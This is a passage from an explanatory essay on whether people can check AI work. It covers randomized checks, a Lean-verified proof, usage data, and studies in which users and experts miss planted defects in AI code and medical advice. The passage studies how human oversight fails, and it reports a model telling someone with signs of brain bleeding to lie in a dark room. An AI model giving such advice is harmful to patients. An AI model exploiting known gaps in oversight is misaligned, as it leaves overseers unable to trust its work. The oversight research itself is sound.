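Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a test that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose an AI has multiplied two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), A and B, and given C as the result. To test C, the checker picks a random column t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If C is correct, the two columns match. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one round of this test takes about three million multiplications, while multiplying A and B by the usual method takes a billion.

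A small case shows how the test catches an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI gives 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of t:

| t | B × t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
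| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

Two of the four choices expose the error. The wrong number is in the second column of C, so it affects the result only when the second number in t is 1.

The same reasoning covers matrices of any size with any number of errors. For any wrong entry, one number in t corresponds to that entry's column. If the rest of t stays fixed, switching this number between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two sides of the comparison, so at most one of the two values makes the gap zero. A single round therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time, and five rounds, each with a new random t, miss it at most 1 time in 32.

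Now suppose the checker makes a mistake in 2 rounds out of 100, and that any mistake gives the wrong verdict. A correct product then passes a round with probability 0.98, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 0.51.

| Rounds | Accepts a wrong product, at most | Accepts a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

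If she wants to accept at most 5 per cent of wrong products and at least 90 per cent of correct ones, only a test of exactly five rounds meets both targets. Zhang and colleagues reach the same number in their own example, which uses slightly different error rates. They also compare the test with redoing the whole multiplication. Redoing it is exact in theory, but they assume that a person would do it correctly only about 94 per cent of the time, so she might accept up to 6 per cent of wrong products, more than the five-round test would. This result depends on how much harder they assume the full multiplication to be. When they halve that figure, redoing the multiplication meets both targets too.

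Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues ran only simulations in which one AI model questioned another, and the questioner chose its own questions, with no guarantee that they would expose an error. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67 per cent of the correct first answers without a change and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct first answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A user who questions a chatbot until she feels satisfied may well leave the hardest claims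 unchecked for the same reason.

### What spot checks can find

Freivalds' test works because at least half of the possible tests will detect even a single wrong entry. Most work does not have this property. Suppose the coding agent copies 200 customer records from the repair shop's paper diary into the new site, and the owner compares 20 of them, chosen at random, with the diary. If the agent swapped the day and the month in a fifth of the records, she will almost certainly notice, because the chance that all 20 records are correct is about 0.8²⁰, or 1 per cent. If it got a single phone number wrong, she has a 10 per cent chance of finding the error. She would have to check 100 records for an even chance of finding it, and all 200 to be sure.

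Spot checks therefore find common faults but often miss rare ones. Missing a rare fault is acceptable in the phone numbers, where one mistake means one customer she cannot reach, but not in the site's pages, where one page without a login check can expose the whole customer list.

Zhang and colleagues show that random checks can work badly when a single fault matters. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. She checks one requirement at random in each round and makes a mistake in up to one round in ten. To be 95 per cent sure of catching a schedule with a single conflict, she must require it to pass 332 checks, but over that many checks a mistake would almost certainly make her reject a perfect schedule. She would do better to check each requirement once.

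According to the PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, anyone who has a formal mathematical proof can rewrite it to spread out any errors, so that a checker needs to read only a handful of randomly chosen symbols. If the statement is false, any supposed proof of it fails this check at least half the time. But this works only for claims in an exact mathematical form, unlike a customer's request for a booking site.

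### A proof that nobody has read

People can check work of almost any size if it is written in a form that a computer can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

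Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that no human understands it yet. Even so, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

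They could do this because of how Lean works. A proof in Lean is a long chain of steps, each of which applies a rule of logic, an axiom or a theorem proved earlier. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, regardless of how clever the step is or who wrote it. Mathematicians therefore have to trust one short program instead of 17 million lines. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, describe this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

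The kernel could contain a bug, so people ran several checkers written by different programmers in different languages. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reported that one of them took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to accept the proof and another took just under 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge and Claude had taken about six weeks to find the proof.

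The fact that Lean accepted the code was not enough to show that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because the code might have proved an easier statement under the same name, or assumed what it was supposed to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people ruled this out. Dozens of them built the library on their own computers and got the same result. They also put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly.

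Hidden assumptions were another danger. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide to checking such proofs, warns that anyone can add axioms to Lean, including false ones. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

No program could check whether Mathlib's formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. It states that whenever the function returns zero, the real part of the input is exactly ½, except in the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. If Mathlib's statement had left out this exception, it would have been false. If a mistake in its definition of the zeta function had kept the function from ever equaling zero,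 the statement would have been trivially true, and Lean would have accepted a worthless proof of it.

Experts in number theory and in Lean had to rule out such mistakes by reading the formal statement and the definitions behind it. They had plenty of time, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared. This also means that neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the statement's wording. As a further test, Sutherland checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

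### How much ordinary work can people specify like this?

The experts had to read only a short statement and its definitions, and they could leave 17 million lines to a machine. The same could work for other tasks if someone can define a correct result exactly, in a form much shorter than the result itself. This is possible for some software. Leonardo de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) describe Cedar, a language that Amazon's cloud business uses for rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote an exact model of the language in Lean and verified components of it.

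Computer scientists have long doubted that formal verification will spread to most software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that it would be hard to justify and manage because real programs change constantly and an exact description of what they should do is often very complex. AI weakens their argument about change. If a model can write 17 million lines of proof in six weeks, it can presumably redo a much smaller proof whenever a program changes. But someone still has to decide what the program should do. Wentworth complained that if he ordered code from a contractor, stating what he wanted in a formal language would take him at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't know exactly what he wants.

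The shop owner could state a few rules: no two customers get the same slot, the server charges the deposit that the page shows, and nobody except her can read the customer list. The voucher shop that sold 100,000 crowns' worth of goods for one crown broke a rule like these. An AI could translate the rules into Lean and prove that her site follows them. But she couldn't read the translation, so she would need someone else to confirm that it matches what she meant. The translation might cover the customer list in the database but leave out the copy that the site emails to her every night. A proof about her code also wouldn't cover the settings at her hosting company unless somebody had included them.

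Other things she cares about can't be stated exactly, such as whether an elderly customer will find the site confusing. Zhang and colleagues likewise exclude creative work, contested judgments and questions of preference from their guarantees. As an extreme case, Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, given his long-term values. Lean could confirm every step, but Wentworth says he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right assumptions about them.

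## Do ordinary users need tools this sophisticated, and can they use them well?

Hardly anyone asks an AI model to prove anything. The largest published record of what people ask for comes from OpenAI, which uses a language model to classify by topic a million messages a month from ChatGPT's adult consumer users. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examines the files that OpenAI released in October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives the figures for people looking up facts, products and recipes.

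| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Over the same period, the share of messages about work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent.

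These figures probably exaggerate the decline in programming. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, so a programmer who switches from the chat window to Codex is no longer counted. The shares also depend on how the company draws its sample. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers used the same sorting instructions and put information seeking at 24 per cent by mid-2025, but the new files give 18.3 per cent for June 2025. The paper sampled only one message from each conversation, which may explain some of the difference.

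Claude's users ask for similar things. In its June usage report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in the chat window and in Cowork, a companion product for longer tasks, by what the user got from them. The most common results were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

The topic of a request is a poor guide to its difficulty. A one-line question about a headache can be harder to answer well than a request for a page of code. People also ask for help outside their own trade. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that 16.8 per cent of work messages concern tasks historically associated with another occupation. The figure is 43.5 per cent among messages about tasks that belong to a particular occupation. Requests like the bicycle repair shop owner's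 for a website are therefore common, and the people who make them are less able to judge the result than someone in the relevant trade would be.

### How far the strongest models exceed these requests

Someone who wants a training plan or a politer email does not need the advanced abilities of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in tests, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Fable can also work on a problem for days and direct more than a thousand other agents.

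OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them the "capability overhang". Its paper for governments, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), estimates this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while it works out an answer. Among subscribers to the same 20-dollar plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Even among paying users at companies, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis and 14 per cent had never used a reasoning model. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports a similar gap between companies, with the top tenth generating 8.3 times as much output per user as typical firms.

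OpenAI concludes that people need training and better access so that they can catch up. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that the company is avoiding the simpler explanation that most people have not found much use for the product.

The figures fit both explanations. Reasoning tokens measure how much work the model did, and someone who asks for a pancake recipe gains nothing from seven times as much work. A person who has never tried data analysis may not know the feature exists, or may have no data to analyze. Some evidence suggests that skill matters too. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed at them. But people who got poor results may have given up early, which would make the remaining users look skilled.

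### What developers recommend

Anthropic doesn't think most people need its strongest model. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, it recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and keeping Fable for ambitious technical projects. This advice deserves some weight because it steers customers towards a model that, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO*, costs half as much per token. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also expects Fable to be no better than Opus in any way that matters "for a thousand household uses".

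Anthropic's own test results partly support this. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office-type work, a judge compares the models' finished documents and ranks the models with Elo ratings, as in chess. Opus 5.5 scored 1,800 and Fable 5.2 scored 1,785, which implies that Opus would win about 52 comparisons in 100. When graders used a fixed list of criteria instead, Fable scored 66.1 per cent and Opus 61.2. The difference is much larger on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Fable met that standard on 41.3 per cent of projects and Opus on 21.3 per cent.

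But Opus 5.5 is also a sophisticated tool. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one of the programming tests in the same table, so Anthropic is telling people to use a very strong model instead of an even stronger one. Many of them use neither. In the spring of 2026, an Opus model answered only 10 per cent of conversations in chat and Cowork, compared with 54 per cent of sessions in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers.

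Anthropic has also given the opposite advice. Its guide *Claude models explained*, from the time of the earlier Fable 5, recommends starting with the most intelligent model available and turning down its effort setting, which controls how much work it puts into an answer. A stronger model often needs fewer attempts, so a finished task can cost less even when each token costs more. If a weak model fails, it can also be hard to tell whether the model or its setup caused the failure.

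The guide's rule of thumb, written for organisations that can run their own tests, is to move up to Fable if Opus does poorly on those tests. The shop owner can't apply this rule to silent defects, because they give her no sign that Opus did poorly.

### Does excess capability cost the user anything?

A tool much more powerful than the task requires arguably does harm as well as wasting money. Its user has more settings to choose from, gives the tool wider permissions, gets longer and more complicated answers, and finds its mistakes harder to spot. The evidence is stronger for some of these problems than for others.

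*Which Claude model should you use?* (Weeks, 2026), a guide for ordinary users, recommends a fast model with "thinking" off for routine work, Opus 4.8 with thinking on at medium or high effort for writing and analysis, and maximum effort only for hard, high-stakes problems. The guide appeared in June, and by November the model to choose was Opus 5.5. More effort isn't always better. *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* (Mowshowitz) found that Opus 5 could keep repeating itself without making progress at high settings. But a user can avoid most of this trouble by picking one model and sticking with it. Mowshowitz does roughly that, because he thinks that for small jobs it matters more not to have to think about settings.

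Wider permissions have more to do with the product than with the strength of the model. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided by itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. Claude Code uses stronger models more often, but a difference of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a mid-range model. The ratings cover decisions rather than access to files and accounts, so they are only indirect evidence about permissions.

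There is some evidence that AI answers are harder to read than the questions users ask. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need for each prompt and each reply, and the replies required about one year more on average. The gap was 1.7 years for apps and websites, where users are often least able to check the work, and almost zero for emails and blog posts. Part of the gap may exist only because people type casually and Claude answers in polished prose. The problem also doesn't clearly get worse as models get stronger. Mowshowitz reports that many people disliked the "endless overly complex sentences" of Opus 5 but found the stronger Fable less annoying, and Anthropic's testers thought that Fable 5.2 communicated more clearly than its predecessors.

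The claim about hidden mistakes is the most worrying and has the least evidence here. A strong model tests its own work, so it should remove obvious faults first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker agent builds 100 booking sites and leaves 40 faults visible to the owners and 10 hidden from them. A stronger agent leaves 2 visible faults and 5 hidden ones. The owners are safer with the stronger agent because it leaves half as many hidden faults. But their own checks now find 2 of 7 faults instead of 40 of 50, which could make them complacent. Usage data can't settle whether this happens, because sorting conversations by topic doesn't show how many errors users missed.

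Fable 5.2's safeguards also have drawbacks. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor safety and automatically sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. If the shop owner pays for Fable and asks how an intruder might get into her site, the answer may come from Opus 4.8.

### Needs vary, and requests are vague

Even if most requests don't need a strong model, most people may still need one from time to time. Suppose that 1 request in 50 does, and that somebody sends five a day. Over a month she sends 150, and the chance that none of them needs the strong model is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and in reality the difficult requests are probably concentrated among fewer people.)

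There is decent evidence that one person's needs vary. About 35 per cent of Claude conversations in chat and Cowork are personal on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people ask more about medical questions, investments and starting a business. Needs also grow over time. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports from a small sample of new accounts that after six months people send about 50 per cent more messages a day and try twice as many different tasks. This is a good reason to have a strong model available, but users still have to recognise which requests need it.

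Stronger tools may also work better for people who can't say exactly what they want. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces advice that Fable 5 is simpler to prompt and that instructions written for older models are often too detailed for it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 takes on large, loosely defined problems. In late 2025, results still depended a good deal on the user. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that long tasks succeeded more often when people broke them into steps and corrected the results along the way.

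These descriptions are plausible, but they come from a developer, not from a trial in which beginners gave vague instructions to weak and strong models. A stronger tool might have supplied the four technical requirements that the Bucharest teacher's co-author had to add for her. But the advice for Fable 5 also includes giving the model criteria for success, so that it can check its results against them. The shop owner never thought to say who may read her customer list, so she would leave that criterion out.

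### Ten medical scenarios

Users can end up with the wrong answer even when the model they are using can produce the right one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions for each scenario.

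The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

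Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another AI model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| AI "patients" using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

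On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People who used them chose the right action no more often than the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The people with a model were significantly worse at naming conditions, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of the people with a model named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would.

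The scoring method may have somewhat inflated the models' scores. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this can't explain why people using a model did worse than people using a search engine.

### Where the exchanges broke down

Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. That was about 26 percentage points lower than the rate for the models alone. The share of participants who gave a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

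The loss described earlier came partly from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Doctors are trained to ask for such details because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Several participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies.

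The models made mistakes of their own. Two of them started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the worst case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

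The later loss matters more for oversight because the right answer was often already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so picking from the model's suggestions at random would have worked nearly as well. When asked to explain their choices, some participants treated the model like a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

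Exam scores would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly cleared the usual pass mark of 60 per cent, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right. The AI patients were a poor guide too. Although told to act as if they knew no medicine, they still did much better than people, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario bore no relation to those of real participants.

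The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than real patients, but they also did not feel the fear and urgency that real patients feel. Most of the conditions were common, and some people would recognise them without help. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are far behind those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

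Better models could plausibly reduce the earlier loss by asking about symptoms the way a doctor does, and the later loss by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. More patients would then leave with the right answer, but those who got a wrong one would have nothing to compare it with.

Some participants caught mistakes despite having no medical training. A few noticed that a conversation was going wrong and steered it back. One seems to have deliberately withheld some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. A patient with stomach pain could do the same by not mentioning that it started after a fatty meal. If the model suggests gallstones and says that fatty meals often bring on the pain, she has a reason to take the suggestion seriously, because it matches a detail she hadn't given the model.

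## Can users spot errors in work they could not have done?

Withholding a symptom is a good way to test an AI's diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis may well fail the test. But many of the checks people make on an AI's work would probably pass even if the work were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how 36 people checked a coding agent's work and determined which checks could have exposed its mistakes.

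Each participant used the agent for six short Python programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges or putting a waiting list in order. The researchers had decided in advance what the agent would get wrong. In two tasks, its code was correct. In two others, the code contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. In the last two, the code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass the automatic checks before they could hand in a task, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

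| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The 36 participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Skill seems to help, although the groups are small. The six beginners fixed 2 of their 12, so two more fixes would have doubled their rate. If skill made no difference, a trend this strong across all 36 people would still turn up about 4 times in 100. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

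### A refund that the code ignored

In one task, the agent had to work out each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The planted defect made the code leave out refunds as well as cancelled charges. The table shows three tests a participant might have run, with invented amounts.

| Charges entered | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
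|---|---|---|
| 50 approved | 50 | 50 |
| 50 approved, 20 cancelled | 50 | 50 |
| 50 approved, 50 refunded | 0 | 50 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The second covers a rule from the task description, but the wrong one. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code was also unlikely to help.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each of the 71 silent defects:

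| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. One of these participants explained that "I assumed the solution was correct" when the tests and the compulsory check passed. Another participant, whose task was to merge duplicate labels regardless of capitalization, noticed that the supplied example did not test capitalization, tried it, and found the defect.

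Users can sometimes think of such a test without programming skill. The bicycle repair shop owner tested a refund before launching her site because shops give refunds. The right input would have exposed any of the six planted defects, so a person who knew the business could have found them without reading the code. But tests like this would not protect her customer list.

Some defects were much easier to find than others. Nine of the 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one fixed a timetable that merged back-to-back classes in the same room, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

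Participants fixed 27.8 per cent of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51.4 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had performed. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks, but they recognised the defect far more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so this is weak evidence that a single success makes people relax again.

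### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. When they succeeded, their confidence was only slightly higher on average. Average confidence was 4.08 for the timetable task, which almost everyone got wrong, and 4.50 for the refund task.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when each rating was compared with the same person's usual rating. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of this difference is probably the time it takes to repair a defect after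 finding it.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger group. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, so a programmer can check a short statement instead of the whole program. In one example, a program should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI's assertion looks sensible but skips pairs of equal numbers, even though the distance between them is zero.

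The researchers showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each. The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not improve their accuracy overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

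The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that an overseer rejects, here 49 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects, here 26 per cent. An overseer can raise her hit rate just by rejecting more of everything, so the hit rate alone does not measure how well she can tell good work from bad.

### When the work is beyond the user

*Looks Fine to Me* mostly tests people on work within their abilities. All the participants knew basic Python, and many could probably have written the functions themselves. The advanced programmers still missed over two fifths of their silent defects, so being able to do the work is not enough to catch its errors. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The beginners came closest to lacking the skills for the work, but they could read and write simple programs, which the shop owner cannot.

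The gap was wider for some participants in a study by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals a data-science exercise that a large American company had used in hiring. Eight had substantial data-science experience. The other 12, who were designers, product managers or software engineers, counted as novices. Everyone had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using the same AI agent.

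The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. Participants therefore needed a stand-in for leaving, and the agent tended to construct one from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, if it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a leaver and then predicts that label from working hours, its predictions will be almost perfect, but the company will learn nothing about who is going to leave.

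Fifteen participants managed to build a model, and eleven of them did not notice that theirs had this flaw. The flaw appeared in the models of 7 of the 9 novices (78 per cent) and 4 of the 6 experts (67 per cent), so one more flawed model among the experts would have made their rate higher than the novices'. Only two participants noticed the flaw or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

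Novices had trouble even when they tried to check. One designer kept reading the agent's output even though, she said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Two other novices left the checking to AI. One had agents criticise each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work that still contained the flaw. People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than anyone else's.

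Ma and colleagues then took the agent away and asked participants to review an analysis with planted errors. Seventy per cent noticed that it left out everyone who had not adopted the software under study. But nobody noticed that the text discussed the meaning of a negative correlation that was practically zero (−0.005). Participants were much better at questioning a statement they could read than at checking it against the numbers behind it.

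### Experts and novices in other fields

Several medical studies directly compare experts and novices. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists assessed 15 invented cases of possible breast cancer, each with an AI risk estimate that either agreed with two specialists' opinion or contradicted it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The table shows how often the doctors recommended the right next step in the first study and chose the right risk category in the second.

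| Readers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected doctors in both studies, but much more in one than in the other. Wrong advice hardly hurt the advanced trainees, while it made the very experienced radiologists right much less often. This may be because the trainees read descriptions that already stated the findings, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Dratsch's radiologists had to read the images themselves, and the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest.

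Other studies find less of an advantage for experts. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors looked for early cancer in videos of the oesophagus. The four experts were more confident than the others regardless of how well they did. The study found no significant difference in how often the two groups gave up a correct diagnosis because of wrong AI advice, but with only four experts, it could easily have missed one. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, includes 11 studies of how expertise affects doctors' use of AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often than novices in four of these studies, and the other seven found no clear relationship.

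Rejecting advice more often helps only if the advice is wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, with help from an AI that was right four times in five. The tutors rejected about 30 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with about 20 per cent for the other group, but they also rejected more of its correct ones, about 18 per cent compared with 11. They overruled the AI more often but were no better at telling when it was wrong. Their training did not make them better at the task itself either, since the two groups were about equally accurate without the AI.

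Experts were more selective about what they rejected in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors but only 10 per cent of the correct ratings. However, they did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

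The last column of the next table shows how many times higher the odds that the output is correct are once an overseer approves it. For the invented website reviewer, whose approval tripled the odds, it would be 3.

| Who judged what | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, assertions (Kaufman and Murali) | 49% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Experts, ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 1.6 |
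| Tutors, verdicts on praise (Chen and colleagues) | 30% | 18% | 1.2 |
| Non-tutors, verdicts on praise (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | 11% | 1.1 |

The errors differed between studies, so the rows can't be used to rank these groups by ability. But approval from any of the groups is only weak evidence that the work is correct. If an assertion has a 50 per cent chance of being right, a programmer's approval raises that chance to about 59 per cent. The *EduPanel* experts' objections are stronger evidence, because the experts were more than four times as likely to object to a wrong rating as to a correct one.

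### Training a model to win approval

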